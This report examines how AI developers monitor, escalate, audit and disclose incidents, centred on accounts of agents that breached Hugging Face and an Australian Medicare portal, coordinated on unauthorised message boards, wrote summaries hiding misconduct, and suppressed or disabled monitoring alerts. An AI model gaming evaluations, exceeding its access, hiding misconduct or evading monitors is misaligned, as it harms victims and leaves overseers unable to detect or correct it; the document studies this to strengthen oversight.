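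According to OpenAI figures reported by IT Brief UK, the company's monitor read tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and raised moderate alerts on about 1,000 conversations, many of which came from staff deliberately testing it. No real conversation reached the highest level of severity. At the false-alarm rate in the example, even 10 million runs would have produced 10,000 false alarms, so OpenAI's monitor is either much more precise or set to flag much less. It is unclear which, because nobody knows how many cases the monitor missed. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every interaction its employees had separately reported. That is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and they would probably also miss a model that hides its misconduct well.

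Some misconduct is too common to review case by case. Models on long tasks write summaries that they later use to continue their work. OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes wrote instructions in these summaries to hide mistakes or misconduct from the user. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026) gives the rate as 2.15 per cent of the summaries monitored, compared with 0.27 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. At the higher rate, a million summaries would contain 21,500 cases. Staff would do better to track the rate, read a sample, and keep individual review for rare, severe events.

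Developers can also have another model read the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues did this because they had about 1,300 very long transcripts and only six days on OpenAI's premises. Their AI reviewers, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description. The first AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the agent had obtained approval, but that approval came from other agents taking part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

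### Escalating, containing and notifying

When a reviewer confirms that a flag is serious, someone has to decide who else should know. The company can set triggers for escalation in advance or leave the decision to whoever is on call. Fixed triggers wake people at night for problems that could have waited until morning. On-call staff can use their judgement, but they may have only part of the information they need. For example, a security engineer may see odd network traffic from the coding model while an alignment researcher reads a chain of thought about getting round a rule. Each might treat what they see as a curiosity and have no reason to contact the other.

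To contain a problem, staff can stop a single run, cut the network connection for a whole class of runs, or block access to the model itself. Broader measures also stop more legitimate work, so responders tend to start with the narrowest one that seems sufficient. The common mistake is to fix the weakness the model exploited and restart before anyone understands why the model was looking for weaknesses.

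The last choice is when to notify those affected. Early notice lets them protect themselves sooner, but the first account will probably attract attention and may contain errors that a later one could avoid. A company also has to find the right person to tell, which is hard when the victim is a government.

Some developers have agreed to reporting deadlines. The EU's code of practice gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they become aware of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Such a deadline does not speed up detection, because a developer that takes two months to notice a breach still has five days from that point to report it.

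### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had at least three warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, where agents that were supposed to work alone had begun to exchange notes. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert, which responders traced to a cyber evaluation whose agents were using such a board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

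The agents' activity then grew so heavy that it knocked out an internal software service on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. The responders took it offline, removed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again and set up a new board.

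According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance in early July. Yet responders had described it in late June, and another team had seen it a month before that. The company says it is still reviewing how it handled these early signals. The July response corrected the software but not the assumption that agents in separate tests would stay separate, an example of what Argyris and Schön call single-loop learning.

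The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the new message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation would score them, so that they could cheat on tasks many of them could not solve.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. It reported the attack to law enforcement before disclosing it publicly on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack.

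On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an OpenAI security monitor raised an alert about agents that were now interfering with OpenAI's own research systems, not about the Hugging Face intrusion. While investigating the alert on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably involved and said so publicly the next day.

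OpenAI recognised its own agents' role in the attack nine days after it began and four days after the victim had announced it. Something other than the attack set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover it. If the agents had stopped operating after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of their role from Hugging Face's investigators.

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. There are two reasons to doubt that this would have prevented the attack. First, OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to detect this kind of behaviour during the investigation, when it already knew what the agents had done. Second, a page on 10 July would have helped only if the person who answered it had stopped the run. The warnings of May, June and early July also reached staff, but the evaluations either continued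 or soon restarted.

The independent review can't establish how OpenAI handled these warnings. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the researchers read date from 7 July or later. The company's own investigation and planned remedies were also out of scope. Although some of the evidence about the agents' conduct comes from outsiders, almost all the evidence about OpenAI's own conduct comes from OpenAI. Much of that evidence is unflattering, which makes it more believable, but OpenAI chose which warnings to include.

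### Who noticed first, and how late

OpenAI learned of another breach from its own records. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government correspondence to reconstruct what followed.

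OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am in an inbox for security tips from the public and went unread for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, 92 days after the breach. OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 days, and the other nine passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records, and the agency rated the incident as low impact.

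*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the government's anger at the delay. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned "that it is better to inform even with partial information".

Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. This is a point in favour of self-monitoring, because OpenAI's log review found an intrusion that the victim had missed. By the time of the hearing, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

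A developer's duty to notify the victim of a breach can conflict with its duty to tell the public. On 18 September the head of information security at Services Australia said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's consent. Staff in the minister's office worried that the company might announce it first. A developer that promises to respect a victim's wishes may therefore have to delay a warning that could help others.

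Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

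The following table includes two less serious cases from a batch of six that OpenAI published on 16 September. In one, a model looking for earnings figures used, without permission, an access key that someone had left exposed online. In the other, an unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into its working summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages.

| Case (2026) | Event | When the developer found it | Who was told, and when | Who noticed first |
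|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, 9 days after the attack began | Hugging Face on 20 July; the public on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days after that | OpenAI, in old logs |
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | – | The public on 30 July, three to four months after the earliest case | Anthropic disclosed the cases |
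| Exposed access key | 15 May | 25 May, 10 days later | The public on 16 September, 114 days after that | OpenAI |
| Altered summaries | 18 July | 9 August, 22 days later | The public on 16 September, 38 days after that | OpenAI |

OpenAI took longer to disclose the Medicare breach than the one at Hugging Face, although in August it knew far more about the Medicare breach than anyone outside the company. It could not have kept the Hugging Face incident quiet for long because the public already knew that someone had attacked Hugging Face, while nobody outside OpenAI was asking about the Medicare portal.

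Reuters reporting, carried by CNA as *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, supports this. It says OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had reported them. OpenAI officials also knew that agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, but chose not to disclose it. The company later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI classified the takeover as a research finding instead of a security breach, which removed the usual reason to disclose it.

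### What the developers changed

OpenAI's main remedy was to extend its monitoring. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and evaluation runs where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It also requires monitoring of Astra-class models whenever they use tools, including in everyday work. Both models in the Hugging Face attack would probably fall under the rule, since the unreleased one was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. But applying the cut-off depends on knowing how capable a model is, and a model in training may pass it before anyone has measured its capability.

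The company is also writing escalation rules. These will list the behaviours that staff must report, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get round a boundary. They will also specify which teams must respond, who may stop a run and who may approve resuming it. Under such rules, the alert of 27 June would have gone beyond the on-call staff, because responders had already found agents coordinating without permission.

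Early evidence suggests that detection has become faster. In July, the alert that exposed the agents came more than a week after they reached the internet, while in the September incident detection took minutes. But the September incident is a single case that OpenAI reported itself, and the company later found that more capable models are harder to supervise, so the improvement may not last.

On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing incidents. IT Pro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that any employee can flag a case and ask the company to publish it, and that OpenAI may publish before it has solved the problem. Previously, the company waited until it could collect several cases, or put them in the documentation for new models. One of the six newly disclosed cases dated from October 2025, eleven months before the public learned of it. OpenAI now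 aims to disclose incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation.

OpenAI's safety and alignment leaders still decide whether to investigate a case, so the framework would have made little difference in the German wiki case if they had agreed with their colleagues that it wasn't worth reporting. But an employee who disagreed would have had somewhere to send the objection, and a written request makes it harder for the company to claim later that nobody raised it.

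In its post of 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI also paused some training. Pauses reduce the chance of another incident while they last, but afterwards the developer depends on its monitors again. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had found no incidents involving Australian government websites. The strength of that assurance depends on how much of its past activity Anthropic has searched.

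### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state is suing under an unfair competition law and also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance.

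The complaint also concerns the reliability of OpenAI's monitoring. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Bonta cited an early October disclosure in which OpenAI said it had discovered that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If that is right, the company may have seen no alerts during some periods because its agents had interfered with the monitoring.

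OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had worked extensively and transparently to understand and address the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). These are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. METR had documented 44 incidents across several major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The two totals probably use different definitions, and a developer that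 searches its logs thoroughly will report more incidents than one that doesn't. If courts and journalists treat a high count as proof of worse conduct, developers will have a reason to search less.

OpenAI's own reports give the state some support on foreseeability. The company admits that, with hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. But the state alleges that the company knew its testing was dangerous, while OpenAI says the people in charge of the response did not know what their colleagues had seen. The court may have to decide whether one team's knowledge counts as the company's knowledge.

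The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, less than OpenAI spends in a day reviewing its logs. The other requests matter more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the lawsuit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. Such an order would have to specify which runs the monitors must cover, since OpenAI already had monitors in July but was not using them on the evaluations that led to the attack.

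## Checking the organisation: internal audit and staff reports

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response either never heard the early warnings about its agents or did not understand them. But California's attorney general accuses the company of having "disregarded red flags" (quoted in The News, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The public accounts do not show whether any of the warnings reached the board.

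If directors get their information about a company only from its executives, they will hear least about the executives' own mistakes. Internal auditors can bypass the managers involved by investigating on the board's behalf, and employees can do so by reporting what they have seen to a director or to someone outside the company.

### What internal audit gives a board

Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that directors are in a weak position because most of them work part-time and executives may tell them what they want to hear. A head of safety or chief risk officer tells the directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that assessment. At the hypothetical developer, the head of safety might report that the coding model's alarms halved in October. The head of internal audit might then report that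 nobody records changes to the model's permissions, so the directors can't compare October with September.

The auditors are the third line in the three lines model, so they don't manage the risks they examine. Schuett suggests that they look for capabilities the evaluators never tested, and sit in when researchers discuss results that could delay their own model. They could also check whether staff follow the substance of the company's safety framework or only complete its formal steps. He thinks superficial compliance is most likely when a framework calls for a pause, because a pause costs so much that everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate.

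Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These are correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to hire good auditors. He also concedes that audits slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an audit that found flaws in that work could have delayed the release by further weeks or months.

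Using public information, Schuett found no leading AI developer that seemed to have an internal audit function. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance as a whole, and no developer appears to have announced an internal audit function since. Large listed companies such as Alphabet, Google's parent, employ internal auditors, but outsiders don't know whether those auditors examine the company's AI safety framework. Anthropic may soon need internal auditors too if it lists on the New York Stock Exchange, which requires every listed company to have an internal audit function. Auditors hired to meet that requirement would probably examine the accounts first.

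### Scope, sourcing, frequency and access

Gomez and colleagues set out four choices for a developer that wants such a unit. The first is whether to audit the models, the systems around them or the company's governance. An audit of only one can mislead. An audit of the coding model's refusals would not reveal that an engineer could copy the whole model to a private disk. An audit of the monitoring system might show that staff would notice a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. Governance audits are the cheapest and delay releases least, because they rely mostly on interviews and documents, so a company that wants an easy audit will be tempted to stop there. Gomez and colleagues warn against this with the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. In 2017 it had risk registers and incident policies, but intruders exploited known flaws that it had failed to patch.

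The second choice is whether employees or an outside firm should do the internal audit. Employees know the company and can examine secret material without taking it off the premises. But people outside may not trust a company that audits itself, and an auditor who came from the safety team may have to audit safeguards she designed, so she would need a cooling-off period first. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, unless it also hopes to sell the company consultancy. However, it would have to see a lot of secret material or rely on less evidence. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work with outsiders, and by 2024 did most of it itself.

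Gomez and colleagues favour putting an employee in charge of internal audit who can bring in specialists. This seems sensible for an AI developer, because very few people know both auditing and frontier models. But it leaves one person exposed to pressure from management. Schuett notes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. A chief executive who can't dismiss the head of audit might still influence her by offering her a better job.

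Developers need to decide separately how often to revise the list of audits and how often to repeat each one. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, requires a fresh risk assessment at least once a year and recommends reviewing it quarterly. The extra reviews take little work, mainly from the head of audit, and they matter because risks can change within months. In August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people closely directed its model, and by November it had found a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An audit plan drawn up in August and not revised would have underrated that danger.

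The last choice is what the auditors may see. In the permissions case, auditors who saw only the organisation chart and the written procedure would find nothing wrong. Under these, the head of security approves changes to the coding model's permissions, and every change needs a second signature. But an engineer mentions in an interview that whoever is on call signs for everyone at the end of the day, and the system logs show that someone widened the permissions on 28 September and that the second signature followed two days later.

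Logs and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are also what a thief would most want. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors examine such material in a sealed computing environment that records what they do and lets nothing out. If a developer refuses even that, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not check. A director who reads "assurance" but skips the explanation will be worse off than before the audit.

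### A plan for one year

The hypothetical developer will release models in early March, July and November 2027, and its new head of audit has to propose an audit plan to the board. A sample plan by Gomez and colleagues allots 100 working days to an audit of cyber evaluations, 100 to one of safety filters and 80 to one of incident response. The plan below uses those three figures, and its other details are invented.

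| Time | Subject | Level | Days | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | Cyber evaluations of the March model | Model | 100 | Repeat a sample of the tests and list any the evaluators dropped |
| March–April | Permissions and logs for internal use | System | 80 | Pick 50 runs from the computing bills and look for each in the monitor's logs |
| May–June | Safeguards on the July model | Model | 100 | Try new attacks, and check that customers will get the version the evaluators tested |
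| July–August | Release decisions | Governance | 40 | Trace two releases from the evaluators' notes to the board's papers |
| September | Incident response | System | 80 | Raise a mock alert one night without warning and time each step |
| October | Cyber evaluations of the November model | Model | 50 | Repeat whatever has changed since February |
| Held in reserve | Anything unexpected | Any | 100 | Depends on the event |

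The total is 550 days, or the work of about three full-time auditors. The mock alert in September is unannounced, like the checks in Beer's audit channel, because a team that knew the date would make sure its best people were on duty.

An ordinary annual cycle would have no October audit and nothing in reserve, so the July and November models would go to customers based on findings about the March model's evaluations. If faults arise at random through the year, an annual audit will find them after six months on average, and by then this developer will typically have released one or two more models. An audit before every release would cut the average delay to two months. Gomez and colleagues put major releases at about 110 days apart, so in practice the gap between models is often shorter than four months.

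Permissions are the weakest point in the plan. The auditors check them in March and April, so if someone widens them in late September, the next regular audit will not start until the following March. By the time it ends, the developer will have released two more models. The reserve is of limited help, because Gomez and colleagues allow six to eight weeks for a rapid review. One that began on 1 October would end between 12 and 26 November, after the November release.

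A program could close that gap by comparing the permissions with the last approved list every night, which auditors call continuous auditing. It would catch the change within a day and save the engineers another round of interviews. But the program needs access to sensitive systems, and someone has to maintain and audit it. It would also miss a change that someone with the right authority approved for a bad reason.

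### When more checkers add little

The developer now has a monitor that reads the logs, a safety team that reviews the flags and an audit unit that examines both. Directors might reasonably think that little can get past all three.

Suppose each misses 10 per cent of serious problems. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same problem in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that a fifth of each one's misses have the same cause, such as a fault in the logs that all of them read. That cause hides 2 per cent of problems from everyone. In the other 98 per cent, each misses about 8.2 per cent independently. If *m* is the share that each checker misses, *s* the share that the common cause hides and *n* the number of checkers, all of them will miss:

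*s* + (1 − *s*) × [(*m* − *s*) / (1 − *s*)]ⁿ

With *m* = 0.1, *s* = 0.02 and *n* = 3, the result is 2.05 per cent. Out of 1,000 serious problems, about 20 would get past all three checks, compared with one if the checks failed independently.

Adding a fourth checker that reads the same logs lowers the figure only from 2.05 to 2.00 per cent. Keeping three checkers and halving the common cause lowers it to about 1.1 per cent. A developer would therefore gain much more from repairing the logs than from hiring another team to read them. The example uses assumed numbers, and nobody has published the size of the common cause at a real developer. It could well be larger than a fifth, because many checks at these companies now rely on closely related models.

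This complicates one of Schuett's recommendations. He wants internal auditors, evaluators and outside assessors to coordinate, because a board that receives many unconnected reports may suffer from "assurance fatigue" and fail to notice what nobody has covered. He would have them use the same concepts, threat models and thresholds, and combine their reports where appropriate. That would make the reports easier to read, but if the shared threat model left something out, the checkers would all have the same blind spot. They could agree on who covers what and still keep their own lists of what might go wrong.

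An engineer who remembers a colleague widening the permissions can report it without the logs. Her memory can be wrong too, but probably for different reasons than the logs, so staff reports are worth having even at a company with good monitors and auditors.

### Power's objection

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors can rarely observe quality or safety directly, so they check the organisation's own system of controls. The organisation responds by building controls that leave a record, and its staff spend more of their time producing records. The auditors then find the records in order, and people are reassured by a result that may have little to do with the work itself. Power called these practices "rituals of verification".

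For example, suppose a company requires a person to review every flag from the coding model's monitor within 24 hours. The auditors pick 40 flags, find that each was initialled on time, and pass the company. But the reviewer may have spent only ten seconds on each flag. If her manager responds to the audit by rewarding prompt signatures, she will spend even less time on each review.

Schuett acknowledges in a footnote that internal audit may attract the same criticism, that the appearance of an audit matters more than its substance. In the text above the footnote, he tells developers that the first to set up an internal audit unit would probably get most of the good publicity, which is a good example of what Power criticises.

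Auditors reply that competent auditors already check both a control's design, meaning whether it would work if people followed it, and its operation, meaning whether there is evidence that they do. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing, where audits found that staff had not followed existing procedures for the 737 MAX. They add that this contributed to fatal accidents, but the evidence for that is weaker. The audits they appear to mean followed the loss of a door panel in January 2024, which killed nobody. The two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019, began with the design of the aircraft's flight-control software.

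Some of the tests that Gomez and colleagues propose would be hard to pass with paperwork alone. An auditor can ask for a case in which the safety framework stopped or changed a decision, and look for releases that went ahead over a recorded objection. She can also use a cryptographic fingerprint to confirm that the model the evaluators tested is identical to the one customers receive. For the 40 flags, she could compare the time stamps with the length of each transcript. If a reviewer closed a 60-page transcript in ten seconds, the initials are not evidence that anyone read it.

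This is a good reply to the audit of the 40 initials, but it doesn't fully answer Power's argument. Once reviewers learn that auditors check reading times, they can leave transcripts open without reading them. Power's evidence is interpretive and draws heavily on British public services and financial auditing, so it does not establish how often audits turn into ritual. A board can get some idea of whether its own audits have done so by reading the findings, because auditors who report only missing signatures have probably stopped looking at the work.

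### Three ways for staff to report

An anonymous channel requires the least from the person reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to provide one for employees who work on severe risks. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update, and must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the report accuses. If the company meets only the legal minimum, a report made on 1 October about the coding model's permissions might not reach the directors until late December, after the November release.

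Anonymity also protects people less than it might seem to. If only three engineers knew about the wider permissions, the manager who reads the report can narrow its source to those three. An investigator may need to ask further questions, so the channel should let her write back without learning the sender's name.

Protected contact with the board lets employees report concerns to people who can overrule the chief executive. A director can also ask the auditors to investigate, so that the employee doesn't have to prove the claim. The arrangement fails if the director forwards the message to the executive it concerns. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. Those reports would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, with a route to the board for complaints about that officer. Jared Kaplan held that post and was also chief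 science officer, so some complaints about research would have gone first to its scientific leader.

Schuett proposes internal auditors as a contact for whistleblowers. They are independent of management but inside the company, so an employee can show them secret material without leaking it. The idea is attractive as long as the auditors protect their sources from the executives they meet every week.

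Contact with outsiders matters most when the board is part of the problem or won't listen. The California law forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who take certain information to the state attorney general or a federal authority. It also protects reports to a manager with authority over the employee, or to a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

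The second ground will probably be easier to use. Few employees can show that a weak safeguard might kill 50 people, but the Act requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so an employee can point to the paragraph her company ignored. If she later sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

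The new law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who finds a problem has to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. Neither law's list of recipients includes journalists or nonprofits such as METR, though METR's staff may be better able to understand a technical warning than a lawyer in the attorney general's office.

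Legal protection is also slow. SpaceX dismissed eight engineers in 2022 after they wrote or helped with an open letter criticising Elon Musk's posts on social media. The engineers sued in June 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*, an appeals court ruled on 10 November 2026 that their case could stay in open court despite their signed arbitration agreements. More than four years after the dismissals, no court has ruled on their allegations. They avoided private arbitration only because a 2022 federal law exempts disputes over sexual harassment and assault. A safety researcher who had signed a similar agreement could not use that exemption for a complaint about an AI model.

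### The dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's security staff called in Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. A week later the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. The fullest account, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (Hindustan Times, reprinting Wall Street Journal reporting), traces the affair to a leak inquiry. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, had reported that a new technique made the model Astra more powerful but revealed less of its thinking.

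The three researchers had argued inside OpenAI against such designs, because monitors that read a chain of thought need the model to write one. Balesni helped draft a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot see. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who later co-wrote the independent review of the Hugging Face attack. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing any with outsiders.

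The table sets out their individual cases, drawing on Hindustan Times and on KJZZ.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | OpenAI had not approved Signal, the messaging app he used, but this was not the only reason |
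| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and removed company secrets first | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked for the access to be removed; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described and promises to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

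Neither side has proved its case in public. OpenAI has not identified the information it says the three mishandled, or the rules it says they broke. Its reply about Wang makes her dismissal harder to understand. If the access was acceptable, the offence must be something she did with it, but she says she told nobody what the email contained. The researchers also say they never received a written explanation. Employers often have legal and ethical reasons to keep such details private, but privacy is no reason to withhold an explanation from the researchers themselves.

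The researchers have not shown that they lost their jobs because of their views on safety. Their evidence is mainly the timing and what they say managers told them in person. They also can't easily prove that they didn't leak information, since the disappearing messages that might have cleared them are presumably gone.

### Why the truth may not settle the effect

People still at OpenAI have to decide what to do before anyone establishes the facts. Imagine an engineer there who has found a dangerous shortcut in a test and is thinking of reporting it. She thinks OpenAI's account is probably true and gives a 30 per cent chance to the researchers'. If the company does punish critics, she puts her own risk of dismissal at 20 per cent. If it doesn't, she puts it at 1 per cent. Her overall risk is:

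0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%

That is nearly seven times what it would be if she trusted the company completely, even though she mostly believes it. OpenAI's account may also worry her for another reason. If three experienced people broke "clear policies" and still say they don't know how, she might break them too.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, also expects the dismissals to discourage people from speaking up, whatever the reason for them. He recalls Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says that OpenAI dismissed him on a pretext in 2024 after he took security concerns to the board. OpenAI has denied that those concerns led to his departure. Still, his account gives employees who are choosing where to raise a concern a reason to be wary of going to the board.

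It is unclear how many OpenAI staff are afraid to speak up about safety. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. But he has a stake in the dispute, and people who are afraid may be more likely than others to contact him. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. The company says spirited and highly critical debates about safety happen there every day, but staff may feel freer to criticise in internal meetings than in messages to METR.

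Some remedies would work under either account. In their letter the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A page of rules could list the approved apps, the subjects that are off limits and who can grant an exception. Anthropic has since done part of this. In October, when it gave METR's staff access much like an employee's, it told its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including the design of its models.

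A board could also require someone outside management to review the dismissal of any safety employee before it takes effect. The reviewer would see the evidence but publish only a conclusion, for example that the company had grounds unrelated to safety reports. This would protect the employee's privacy and give colleagues an independent finding, so they wouldn't have to rely on either party's account. The review would delay the removal of someone who really was leaking, so the company would need the power to suspend access in the meantime.

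### Warning signs

A lack of staff reports is easy to misread, because it may mean that the company has no problems or that staff have stopped trusting the reporting channel. The usual number of reports helps to distinguish the two. If employees send an average of six reports a quarter, independently of each other, the chance of a quarter with none is e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400. If they average one, the chance is 37 per cent, so an empty quarter means very little. If reports stop suddenly in the weeks after a dismissal, that deserves attention even when the usual number is small.

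The incidents that monitors find can also show whether staff use the reporting channel. If the log review finds ten serious cases in a year, and employees already knew about seven but had reported only one, the channel exists but staff aren't using it. An auditor can ask each person who kept quiet why, provided that her questions can't get them into trouble. Reports that reach journalists or regulators without first going through the company suggest the same problem.

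The history of its reports gives the clearest signs of whether internal audit is working. A board can compare the first draft of a critical finding with the final version and ask who requested each change. It can count overdue findings and check whether the same one returns every year under a new title. It should also look at which audits management asked to postpone. If a review of release decisions is postponed twice, from July to the following January, the company may release two more models before the directors learn who overruled whom in those decisions.

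## Why monitoring readings lose meaning when the monitored system learns

Directors with good auditors and candid staff can still misread a falling number of flags. The flag rate, which is the share of tasks that a monitor flags, depends on two quantities at once. Leaving false alarms aside:

flag rate = misconduct rate × detection rate

Suppose the hypothetical coding model misbehaves in 10 per cent of its tasks and the monitor detects 80 per cent of those cases. The monitor then flags 8 per cent of all tasks. After the model has another round of training, the monitor flags only 1 per cent. If the monitor still detects 80 per cent of cases, the model now misbehaves in 1.25 per cent of tasks. If the model misbehaves as often as before, the detection rate has fallen to 10 per cent. Both rates may also have changed, and it is impossible to tell from the flag rate alone which of these happened.

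| Situation | Misconduct rate | Detection rate | Flags in 10,000 tasks | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 80% | 800 | 200 |
| After, if only conduct changed | 1.25% | 80% | 100 | 25 |
| After, if both changed | 5% | 20% | 100 | 400 |
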